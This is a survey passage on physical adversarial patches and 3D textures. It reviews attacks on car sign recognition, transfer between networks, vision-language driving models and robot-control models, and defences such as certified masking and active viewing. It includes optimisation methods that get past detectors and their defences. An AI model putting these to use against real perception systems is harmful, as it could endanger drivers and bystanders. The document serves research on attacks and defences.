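Attacks worked much less well in tests on cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested flat stickers meant to stop a car from recognising a sign. They used four car models from 2023 and 2024, from leading brands in the United States, with a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. They rebuilt three published attacks and optimised each one on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Not every car recognises both signs, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector.

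The researchers set up the signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and drove towards them at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, three times per combination. All four cars recognised the ordinary signs every time. Two combinations, both involving the stop sign and the same car, hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against networks other than those used to make the stickers. The attack with the best reported figure, 89.8%, failed on every car.

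Poor reproduction is an unlikely explanation, because the rebuilt attacks succeeded in 61%, 85% and 99% of cases against the networks used to make them. These rates are close to or above the original papers' figures.

One explanation is that the cars keep signs in memory. The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted to the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work every time the car could recognise the sign. If the car has $n$ independent chances and the sticker works each time with probability $p$, the sign stays hidden with probability $p^n$. For $p = 0.9$ and $n = 10$, this is only 35%. The same memory makes a fake sign more effective, because the car needs to recognise it only once. If $p$ is now the probability of recognising the fake sign at each chance, this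 happens with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. Successive frames resemble each other, so real attacks will not follow these formulas exactly.

Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated published results with such a rule. The success rates of some attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the network. But memory can't fully explain why attacks failed on the road, because the one car without memory also recognised the sign in every attack, and both successful attacks were against a car with memory. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own networks probably also contributed.

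A 3D model would not have made these stickers work, since traffic signs are flat. Succeeding at every moment would be at least as hard for a 3D patch, because a curved surface changes its appearance more as the car passes. *AdvSerial* tries to achieve this by penalising breaks in a run of successes, but it tested its clothes only on networks the researchers ran themselves.

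## Does a patch made against one network fool others?

A pattern made against one network often makes other networks err, but they rarely give the wrong label the attacker chose. In simulation, methods designed for transfer produce the chosen label more often. In one test, objects optimised against a single classifier received the chosen label from ten other classifiers in 65% of views on average, compared with 3% for objects made by a more direct method. Most of this evidence concerns whole-surface textures, but the 3D logo, a bounded patch, had success rates of 42% and 46% on detectors that were not used to train it.

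Transfer matters because phone and car makers keep their networks secret, so a real attacker usually has to optimise the pattern on one network (the source) and use it to attack another (the victim).

### Why a pattern may not carry over

Networks trained on similar photographs learn partly similar features, so some patterns that fool one network also fool others. But the search tests the patch only on the network it is made against, so it keeps any colour change that raises the target label's score there, even one that works only because of a quirk in that network's weights.

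This overfitting can be severe. In *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) optimised the vertex colours and positions of 3D objects against ResNet-101, with no limit on the colour changes, as a control for their own method. ResNet-101 gave the target label in 99.9% of random views. Ten other classifiers gave it in only 0.8% to 8.7% of views, and the highest rate came from ResNet-152, a deeper version of the same design.

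A chosen label is harder to transfer than just any error. ImageNet classifiers have 1,000 labels, so an untargeted attack can succeed with 999 of them and a targeted attack with only one. The usual loss makes this worse, as Byun, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input*, explain from earlier work. If $z$ is the source network's score for the target label $\hat{y}$, the derivative of the cross-entropy is

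$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = P(\hat{y} \mid I) - 1$$

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target class's logit, $z$, shrinks from −0.5 when the source network gives that class a probability of 50% to −0.001 at 99.9%. The search therefore almost stops once the probability is high, although fooling a different network might take a much stronger pattern. To avoid this, Byun and colleagues use the loss $L = -z$, whose derivative is always −1, and run the search for 300 steps.

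Attacks without a source network, such as ComplicitSplat, avoid this problem.

### Training against several networks

If the attacker optimises against several networks at once, a quirk of one network contributes less to the result. Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable 3D Adversarial Textures using End-to-end Optimization*, did this with textures that cover a 3D model of a tank. For $n$ networks $K_1, \dots, K_n$ and a rendered image $I$, their loss is

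$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \, \mathrm{CE}(K_j(I), \hat{y}) + \lambda \, \mathrm{TV}(I)$$

Pestana and colleagues gave all six networks the same weight, $w_j = 1$. Two were ordinary versions of DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3. The other four were adversarially robust, meaning their training included images altered by an attack, so faint noise no longer fools them easily. Changing their predictions takes colours and shapes that resemble the target object, and other networks are more likely to respond to those too. They report that textures optimised against this mixture transferred better than those optimised against ordinary networks alone, but they illustrate the difference with one pair of ostrich textures and give no success rates for the comparison.

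Six textures, each made for a different target label, were tested on 18 ImageNet classifiers with eight views and 21 backgrounds. DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 are also among the 18, possibly with different weights. The table shows how often the classifiers still gave the correct label, "tank".

| Texture on the tank | Correct label, average of 18 classifiers |
|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% |
| Made for "banana" | 8.7% |
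| Made for "ostrich" | 3.6% |
| Made for "gorilla" | 3.0% |
| Made for "chameleon" | 1.9% |
| Made for "tree frog" | 1.2% |
| Made for "strawberry" | 0.1% |

These figures count any wrong label as a success, even though each texture was designed to produce a specific one, and the classifiers already mislabelled 27% of the images of the original tank. Inception-ResNet-v2 still recognised the "banana" tank in 33.5% of images, while VGG-16 never did. However, VGG-16 recognised even the original tank in only 30% of images.

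As a control, the researchers wrapped a photograph of a banana around the tank. Most predictions were still "tank", and "banana" appeared only once among the top five labels. The test used only a few views and four backgrounds, but it suggests that a picture of the target object isn't enough to fool a classifier.

They then trained new textures in front of desert or grassland backgrounds and report that average accuracy fell from 13.0% to 1.9%. This probably overstates the benefit. The 13.0% is given as the average for the six textures in the table, but those six average 3.1%. Including the unaltered tank raises the average to 13.1%, so the researchers seem to have counted it by mistake. Without it, accuracy would have fallen from about 3% to 2%. All of these tests were simulated.

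### When the networks disagree

Averaging the losses works poorly if one network's gradient calls for a brighter texel and another's for a darker one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this for the car camouflage that they also tested from all sides in CARLA. They measure how far two networks agree by the cosine of the angle between their texture gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$:

$$S = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{|g_a|\,|g_b|}$$

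The value ranges from 1, when both gradients point in the same direction, to −1, when they point in opposite directions. The researchers start with the least similar pair of detectors, then add whichever detector has the lowest maximum similarity to those already chosen. The resulting set is YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet.

Using such different networks makes their gradients conflict more, so the method adjusts the gradients before adding them. Suppose a patch has two texels. The attack on network A improves fastest if their colours change by (4, 0), and the attack on network B improves fastest if they change by (−1, 1). The plain sum is (3, 1). Its effect on the attack against B is −1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = −2, so this step strengthens the attack on A but weakens the attack on B.

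The adjustment makes the two gradients perpendicular and equally long, while keeping them as close as possible to their original directions. They become about (2.9, 0.6) and (−0.6, 2.9), which add up to (2.4, 3.5). Using this sum as the step improves the attack on A by 4 × 2.4 = 9.6 and the attack on B by −2.4 + 3.5 = 1.1. Liu, Wang and colleagues apply the adjustment separately to blocks of 16 × 16 texels, because the networks' gradients may align on a car's roof but conflict on its doors. They also give more weight to detectors that are harder to fool.

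Their loss also reduces the strength and variation of each network's internal features in the part of the image that shows the car. Without this term, the success rate in simulation fell from 82% to 69% on unseen convolutional detectors and from 80% to 65% on unseen transformers. Success again means a confidence below 50%.

| Detectors | Simulation | Printed camouflage on a 1:18 model car |
|---|---|---|
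| The four used in the search | 77% | 66% |
| Other convolutional detectors | 82% | 73% |
| Other transformer detectors | 80% | 71% |

Patterns usually work better on the networks used to make them than on unseen ones. One possible reason for the opposite result here is that the selection favoured unusual detectors, which may also be harder to fool.

Transfer depended on which networks the camouflage was made with, as well as how many. Camouflage made with Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which have similar designs, transferred much less well than camouflage made with more varied combinations. Success rose as the set grew from two detectors to four, but a fifth added very little. Camouflage made with the transformer Swin-T alone transferred better to convolutional detectors than camouflage made with YOLOv3, which is also convolutional. Swin-T's gradients were more similar to those of the convolutional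 detectors, so the type of architecture can be a poor guide to transfer.

A camouflage made against two detectors transferred unevenly to segmentation networks, which assign a label to every pixel. The researchers tested it on three of these networks, and the overlap between the predicted and true area of the car fell from 84% to 71% on the first, from 84% to 80% on the second and from 85% to 55% on the third. When they replaced one of the detectors with the first segmentation network during the search, the overlaps fell to 38%, 63% and 27%.

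### Drawing a flat image on many 3D objects

Byun and colleagues use 3D rendering to improve an attack that produces an ordinary 2D image. They reason that people can recognise a photograph printed on a cushion or mug even when it is bent and unevenly lit. Likewise, if an altered image really looks like the target class to the source network, the network should still give the target label when the image appears on a 3D object.

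At each step, their program randomly picks a package, a pillow or a book and draws the current image on its surface. It renders the object from a random angle of up to 35 degrees in each direction, with random distance, lighting and background. The gradient runs back through the renderer to the flat image, and the program limits the change to each colour value to 16/255. Averaging over these random choices is the same as in EOT, but its purpose here is to make the image fool other networks.

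The victim network receives only the finished flat image, not a 3D object. Hull and colleagues obscure this difference by listing the work among texture attacks on multiple objects.

The researchers tested 1,000 images, each with an assigned target label. The table compares two versions of their attack that differ only in how they vary the image during the search. Each figure is the share of images that the victim network classified as their target label.

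| Source → victim | Random resizing | 3D objects |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 82.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 44.6% | 74.5% |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 44.3% | 76.6% |
| DenseNet-121 → Inception-v3 | 32.1% | 64.1% |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 11.9% | 52.5% |
| Inception-v3 → VGG-16 | 4.8% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 0.2% | 4.6% |
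| ResNet-50 → Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 1.7% | 8.7% |

The 3D objects helped most where the resizing version transferred poorly. Across all pairs, the average success rate was 47.0%, compared with 28.3% for the best earlier combination of methods. The attack was much less successful against adversarially trained networks, none of which gave the target label for more than 8.7% of the images.

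More distortion helped only up to a point. In a test with just the pillow, DenseNet-121 gave the target label to 8% of the images made with Inception-v3 when the angles stayed within 5 degrees. The rate rose to 32% with angles up to 35 degrees, then fell to 30% at 45. The package, pillow and book worked better than a set of six objects that added a cup, a T-shirt and a ball. The method takes about a minute per image, compared with 12 to 32 seconds for the resizing version.

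Training a 3D patch from many angles provides some of this variety, but the control experiment by Huang and colleagues shows that this isn't enough to make a chosen label transfer. Their directly optimised objects kept the target label from random viewpoints on the source network but failed on almost every other network.

### Changing many colours together

Huang and colleagues' own method, TT3D, makes it harder for the search to produce noise that suits only one network. They first reconstruct an object from photographs as a neural scene model. This model does not store a separate colour for each point. For a vertex at position $x$, it computes the colour

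$$c = M(G(x))$$

Here $G$ looks up a list of learned numbers in a 3D grid around the point, and $M$ is a small neural network that turns the list into a colour. The attack changes the grid's numbers and the weights of $M$, so one adjustment recolours many vertices at once, and the resulting patterns look less like noise. The attack also moves the vertices slightly, with penalties that keep the object's shape and appearance close to the original.

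The test covered 100 objects from 30 ImageNet categories, each rendered from 100 random viewpoints. The table shows how often classifiers gave the target label.

| Source → victim | Direct optimisation | TT3D |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 → itself | 99.9% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-101 → ResNet-50 | 4.9% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-101 → VGG-16 | 1.6% | 58.3% |
| ResNet-101 → Swin-B | 2.9% | 69.8% |
| ResNet-101 → ViT-B/16 | 2.4% | 55.8% |
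| DenseNet-121 → itself | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 1.1% | 71.0% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 1.7% | 57.6% |
| DenseNet-121 → Swin-B | 2.7% | 55.2% |
| DenseNet-121 → ViT-B/16 | 1.7% | 36.5% |

TT3D did slightly worse on the source networks and far better on all the others. It averaged 65% over ten unseen classifiers with ResNet-101 as the source and 51% with DenseNet-121. Most of the effect came from colour. Without the shape changes, objects made with ResNet-101 still received the target label from ResNet-50 in 77% of views.

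Swin-B and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers, so a texture made with a convolutional network can make a different kind of architecture predict a chosen label. This partly fills a gap in the older experiments on classifiers, which tested only convolutional networks.

Huang and colleagues also tested the objects in a different renderer, Blender. The average success rate on unseen classifiers fell from 65% to 48% for objects optimised against ResNet-101 and from 51% to 35% for those optimised against DenseNet-121. Huang and colleagues describe this as no significant degradation, which understates drops of 17 and 16 percentage points.

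The researchers also 3D-printed 20 objects and filmed them with a phone against three backgrounds. The classifiers gave the target label in 76% to 92% of frames. The researchers had used these same networks to make the objects, so the rates measure how well the attack works after printing, not whether it transfers to other networks.

### Models that combine images and language

Tests of 3D textures on vision-language models, which process pictures together with text, have given mixed results. Huang and colleagues showed BLIP, a captioning model, three views of each of 100 TT3D objects. The caption contained the target label in 32% of cases.

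They also tested Grounding DINO, which locates objects named in a text prompt, and report a 77% success rate. That figure is hard to interpret because each picture contained one object on a white background and the paper gives no comparable rate for unaltered objects. A detector prompted with "strawberry" may well mark the only object in the picture, even without a patch.

Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested car textures in CARLA on Dolphins, a model that answers questions about driving scenes. In such a model, an image encoder turns the picture into features, and a projector converts these into input for the language part. Kong and colleagues optimised their texture to make the features as different as possible from those of the unaltered car. They did not target a particular answer, so the same texture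 can disrupt answers to many questions.

They compared it with several earlier car camouflages, including Dual Attention Suppression, FCA and RAUCA. The table shows the attack success rate for three kinds of task.

| Texture | Planning | Prediction | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dual Attention Suppression | 36% | 16% | 5% |
| FCA | 26% | 24% | 4% |
| RAUCA | 14% | 40% | 18% |
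| Kong and colleagues | 78% | 56% | 28% |

Kong and colleagues' average of 54% appears to come from a search that used Dolphins' own features, so it is weak evidence about transfer. The earlier textures test transfer better, and they averaged only about 18% to 24%. They rarely disrupted perception, although their makers designed them to fool networks that recognise objects.

The random texture never succeeded on these tasks, but it changed the wording of the answers considerably. The new answers had an average similarity of 0.60 to the originals, where 1 means identical text. Measuring only text similarity would therefore exaggerate the effect of an attack on a language model.

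No one seems to have published a success rate for a 3D texture or patch against CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well an image matches a caption, or against the large general-purpose AI assistants.

### Robot-control models

*Tex3D* tests models that take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The attack recolours an object the robot has to handle. The main experiments used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and assumed white-box access to the robot-control model. Its simulator provides no gradients with respect to textures, so the researchers added a second, differentiable renderer. Without an attack, switching renderers changed the failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points.

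On the spatial tasks, the model OpenVLA failed in 15.6% of trials with ordinary objects and in 95.8% with adversarial textures. Random noise on the object raised the failure rate only to 24.6%, and plain green, red, yellow or blue objects raised it to between 18.8% and 24.4%. An unfamiliar appearance therefore explains little of the increase under adversarial textures.

The researchers then moved textures from one model to another. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the results for the model π0.5 were:

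| Texture on the object | Failure rate of π0.5 |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.8% |
| Random noise | 7.4% |
| Made against OpenVLA | 32.1% |
| Made against π0, an earlier model of the same family | 54.8% |
| Made against π0.5 itself | 69.3% |

A texture made against an unrelated model lost more than half of its effect but still caused far more failures than noise did. Any failed task counts as a success for the attack, and causing any failure transfers more easily than causing a particular label.

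*Tex3D* stores one colour per vertex, partly to prevent overfitting, because a mesh usually has far fewer vertices than its texture has texels. This appears to contradict Huang and colleagues, whose directly optimised vertex colours hardly transferred. The different goals may explain the discrepancy, since a pattern that only has to disturb a robot's movements can be much less precise than one that has to make a network it was not made for output "strawberry".

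The researchers also 3D-printed objects for a real robot arm and ran 100 trials per task. With adversarial textures, the robot failed in about 67% of trials when they varied the object's position. A flat patch caused failures in 41% to 51% of trials, and a flat patch trained with EOT caused failures in 50% to 57%. The texture and the flat patch covered different surfaces, as with AdvCaT.

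## What defences work against patches on 3D objects?

Defences work best against a small patch whose maximum size the defender knows, and worst against patterns that cover most of an object. Masking methods can prove that no patch up to a set size will change a classifier's label for a particular image. One set of printed clothes got past nine defences for person detectors in 65% to 98% of video frames.

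Each approach depends on a different assumption:

- Finding and removing a patch works only if the patch looks different from the rest of the picture.
- Certified masking works only if the patch fits inside a region of known size.
- Training on attacked examples works only if those examples resemble the real attack.
- Looking again from another angle works only if the pattern fails from some position that the camera can reach.

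### Masking the image twice

The best-known certified defence for classifiers is *PatchCleanser*, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021). It tries blank square masks all over the picture because the defender doesn't know where the patch is. If a mask hides the whole patch, the classifier receives an ordinary picture with a hole in it and usually still gives the correct label.

The masks have to be close enough together that one of them always hides the entire patch. For an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch at most $p$ pixels wide and $k$ masks in each row, the spacing $s$ and the mask width $m$ are

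$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six masks per row, the spacing is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. A patch that starts at column 40 ends at column 71, which is inside the mask that covers columns 33 to 96. The same spacing applies vertically, so there are 36 masks in total.

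The program then works as follows:

1. Classify the picture 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label and list every mask that gave a different one.
3. Take each listed mask in turn, leave it in place and add each of the 36 masks as a second one. If the label stays the same every time, return it.
4. If no label passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

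A patch might make a classifier label a dog as a cat. Most masks leave the patch visible and give "cat", but the mask that hides it gives "dog". The label stays "dog" when a second mask is added to that picture, because the patch is already hidden, so the program returns "dog". Another mask might hide half of the patch and give "fox". One of the second masks hides the whole patch and gives "dog", so the program rejects "fox".

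The guarantee applies to any image that the classifier labels correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks when no patch is present. With 36 masks, there are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 such combinations. If they all give the correct label, the program can't return a wrong one:

- The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because at least one mask hides the patch and gives the correct label.
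- A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch.
- The program can't fall back on a wrong majority label, because the mask that hides the patch gives the correct label, which passes the second round first.

The argument does not depend on the patch's colours, so it holds for any content. It also holds against an attacker who has the classifier's weights and knows exactly how the defence works.

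Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass this check. With a vision transformer and a patch covering 2% of the image, Xiang and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier method they tested. The remaining images have no guarantee, but an attack on them may still fail. Accuracy on images without a patch was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below that of the undefended network.

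The main drawback is computing time. Classification took about 0.67 seconds per image with 36 masks. Using fewer masks cut this to 0.08 seconds, but the masks had to be larger, and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

### Certified results since 2021

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent certified accuracy, 75.5% against a 2% patch, with only one round of masking. It places the masks so that $k$ of them each completely cover any possible patch. If the classifier's labels for the masked images disagree, the program returns a label that appears exactly $k$ times, or the most common label if no label does.

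However, the 75.5% is still unproven, because their theorems show only that the masks cover the patch often enough, not that the voting rule then picks the correct label. Suppose $k$ is 6 and the six masks that hide the patch all give the correct label, "dog". A worst-case attacker might find a pattern that gives "dog" under one more mask and "cat" under all the others. "Dog" then appears seven times, not six, so the rule returns the majority label, "cat".

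The claimed speed is also doubtful. By the paper's formula, covering a 32-pixel patch six times with 48-pixel masks takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 classifications, while PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs at most 666.

The certificate for a test image requires a clean copy and the correct label, and a camera in use on the street has neither. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, point out that masking methods such as PatchCURE, a 2024 successor to PatchCleanser, can recover the correct label from an attacked picture but can't certify it. Without the clean copy and correct label, the program can only check whether the masked pictures get the same label as the unmasked one. If an attack has succeeded, the picture with the patch masked gets a different label, so the check always fails.

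MRCert uses up to four masks at once to decide whether the picture contains a patch and whether the recovered label is safe. In a test on attacked ImageNet pictures, it certified the correct label for 24.8% of pictures with a 32-pixel patch and 35.1% with a 16-pixel patch. PatchCURE certified none, but it recovered the correct label for 62.2% of the pictures with a 32-pixel patch, compared with 49.0% for MRCert.

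The table shows results on ImageNet with a patch covering about 2% of the picture. The figures for Greedy Cutout, which trains the classifier on partly hidden pictures, come from Lyu and colleagues.

| Defence | Accuracy without a patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser (2021) | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout training (2023) | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| PatchCURE (2024) | 81.4% | 53.4% |
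| CertMask (2025), proof incomplete | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| MRCert (2026) | 81.3% | 39.5% |

Excluding CertMask, the best figure in the table has risen by less than three points since 2021. Some later work had other aims. PatchCURE was meant to be faster, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that identify several objects in one picture.

Certified accuracy also depends on what the classifier has to recognise. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With an ordinary ResNet-50, certified accuracy was 4.8%. A mask over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. In a smaller network, the error rate was between 50% and 59% with masks over the centre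 and about 3% with masks at the border.

Retraining the ResNet-50 on signs covered by random pairs of the defence's masks, with extra masks over the centre, raised certified accuracy to 60.0%. With the defence running, accuracy on clean signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%, compared with 99.2% for the ordinary network without any defence.

Saxena and colleagues also tested actual patches, all digital, which they had optimised against the undefended networks. PatchCleanser slightly lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy under attack, from 76.6% to 74.6%. With the retrained network, accuracy was 85.7%.

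### When a 3D patch no longer fits the mask

A certificate applies to the pixels in a picture, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker optimised the patch on a flat image or on a 3D model. Curvature, folds and uneven light change how the patch looks, but the certificate covers any pixel values inside the patch region. It holds only if the patch appears no larger in the picture than the defender planned for and the pixels outside it stay unchanged. A glossy table that reflects the patch, for example, could change those outside pixels.

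A patch can easily become too large for the defence's masks when the camera moves closer. If it appears 32 pixels wide from 2 metres away, it appears about 64 pixels wide from 1 metre, and masks designed for the smaller size then give no guarantee. The defender can plan for the larger size from the start, but this lowers certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues measured 46.1% for a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and 20.5% for one of 112 × 112, which covers a quarter of the picture.

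Several patches on one object are also harder to defend against, and a pattern that repeats all over a shirt amounts to many patches. For two patches, the program has to hide two places at once, and the proof requires correct labels under every combination of four masks. In a test on 500 pictures, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each and 63.2% against a single patch of 2%. Zhou, Wei and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor a competing method certified any picture against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels.

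Masking cannot defend against a texture that covers the whole object, because any mask that hides the pattern also hides the object, leaving nothing from which the classifier could recover the correct label. These certificates therefore don't cover the textures applied to an entire turtle or tank, though they might cover a sticker on the turtle's shell. None of the four masking papers with results tested patches on rendered or printed 3D objects. For a turning object, the guarantee would also have to hold separately in every view.

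### Adversarial clothes against nine defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, tested nine defences for person detectors against clothes whose pattern covers most of the wearer. None of the defences offered a certificate.

Five of the defences alter the picture before it reaches the detector. LGS weakens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. IDBD and Jedi look for areas of high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are:

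$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of pixels with value $i$. A plain area has an entropy of 0, and an area with four equally common values has an entropy of 2. SAC and NAPGuard instead use a network trained to recognise patches.

FNC and APE limit unusually strong signals inside the detector. UDF adds a specially trained frame to the picture. Adversarial training uses a detector trained on attacked pictures, but those attacks changed each colour value by at most 4/255 and contained no patches.

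The researchers first enlarged a flat patch in simulation to see how its size affected FNC. At the usual size, FNC kept the detector's average precision above 53%, compared with 37% without a defence. When the patch was 1.5 times as wide and the attacker had optimised it against FNC, the defence no longer helped. The patch file had 300 × 300 pixels at every size, so a larger patch gave the attacker no more values to adjust, but more of its detail survived in the picture.

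They then optimised textures for a shirt and trousers on a 3D model of a person, and had the clothes made from printed fabric. They optimised one texture against the undefended detector, Faster R-CNN, and another, the joint texture, against three versions of it: undefended, adversarially trained and protected by FNC. They did not use the other seven defences to optimise the joint texture.

Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack succeeded if the detector failed to draw a sufficiently accurate box around the person with a confidence above 0.5. In the table, a better defence has higher precision and lower attack success.

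| Defence | Precision in simulation, random texture | Precision in simulation, joint texture | Attack success in print, texture made without a defence | Attack success in print, joint texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0.2% | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 94% | 11% | 5% | 65% |
| FNC | 89% | 4% | 95% | 98% |
| LGS | 89% | 1% | 28% | 83% |
| IDBD | 88% | 1% | 25% | 70% |
| SAC | 48% | 1% | 96% | 96% |
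| APE | 88% | 0.4% | 92% | 95% |
| UDF | 73% | 2% | 73% | 81% |
| Jedi | 89% | 17% | 79% | 88% |
| NAPGuard | 87% | 1% | 96% | 96% |

Adversarial training is much less effective when the attacker has prepared for it. It stopped nearly all attacks with clothes made for the undefended detector, but only about a third of those with the joint texture. Clothes optimised against the adversarially trained detector alone succeeded in 77% of frames.

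SAC and NAPGuard had exactly the same results as no defence for every set of printed clothes, probably because their networks never recognised the clothing as a patch. Even without an attack, SAC lowered precision to 48% when the clothes had a random texture.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the large area the clothes cover. Defences worked best when the wearer stood sideways, which leaves less of the pattern visible. From the front, the joint texture succeeded in more than 80% of frames against every defence. Removal also fails because a program that blanks out the clothes removes most of the person.

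The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The researchers varied the pattern's size only for FNC, using flat patches in simulation. They didn't print a small patch and test it against all nine defences under the same conditions, so we can't tell how much of the failure comes from coverage. The percentages from the printed tests are based on just 128 frames.

### Training on rendered attacks

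Adversarial training can use patches on 3D objects too. Let $A(p, x; s)$ be the picture of scene $x$ with patch $p$ from camera position $s$, and let $y$ be the correct answer. The ideal training goal is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{s} \big[ L(f_\theta(A(p, x; s)), y) \big]$$

The inner search finds the patch that best fools the network across many views, as an attacker would. The outer search adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ so that it classifies the object correctly despite the patch. This takes a lot of computation, because every change to the weights requires a new patch.

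*Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the inner search by training the network on varied substitute patches that aren't tailored to it. The program projects each patch from its place in the 3D scene into the camera's image, so the patch's shape in the image changes correctly as the camera moves. The variety is also meant to prevent the network from learning to resist only one attack.

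There is some independent evidence that such training helps against flat patches. Detectors that Hingun and colleagues trained to resist patches failed on fewer than one traffic sign in five. There is no comparable figure for a classifier trained only on rendered 3D patches, because Wu and colleagues combine this training with a moving camera.

### Looking again from another angle

A person who notices something odd on an object can step to one side and look again. Wu and colleagues built this into a system for face recognition and object detection. One network interprets the current picture together with a memory of earlier ones:

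$$\{\hat{y}_t, b_t\} = f(o_t, b_{t-1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the picture at step $t$, $b_t$ is the updated memory and $\hat{y}_t$ is the current answer. A second network computes the camera's next move from $b_t$.

In theory, the best next view is the one that reduces uncertainty most. If the system gives two people an equal chance of being the person in front of the camera, its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 1 bit. If a view from the side changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. A patch on a face often has less effect from the side, and a side view also shows parts of the face that the patch doesn't cover.

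Wu and colleagues report that their system reduced the average success rate of attacks it had not trained on by 95%, without lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs. The reduction is relative, so an average success rate of 60% would fall to 3%.

If the system plans only its next view, the camera can return to places it has already visited. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore reward the system for the combined result of several moves. They train it by trial and error, using reinforcement learning, so the simulator doesn't have to provide gradients.

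Their tests include classifiers for 3D objects, face recognition and detectors for driving. They again report a 95% reduction in attack success, and say that accuracy without an attack stayed the same or improved. They also tested adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Unlike a certificate, these tests cover only the attacks the researchers tried, so a better attack might still succeed.

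Both papers define the patch as a rectangle of fixed height and width. A texture that covers the whole object and is optimised for every viewing direction should be harder to defend against, because another view may show more of the same pattern. Moving the camera once would often not have helped against the textures that fooled Inception-v3 from most angles.

The defence also needs a camera that can move or an object that turns in front of it. A robot can move around a mug, and a phone can prompt its user to turn their head. A fixed surveillance camera depends on the person turning, and a car approaching a sign gets a closer view but little more of the sign's side.
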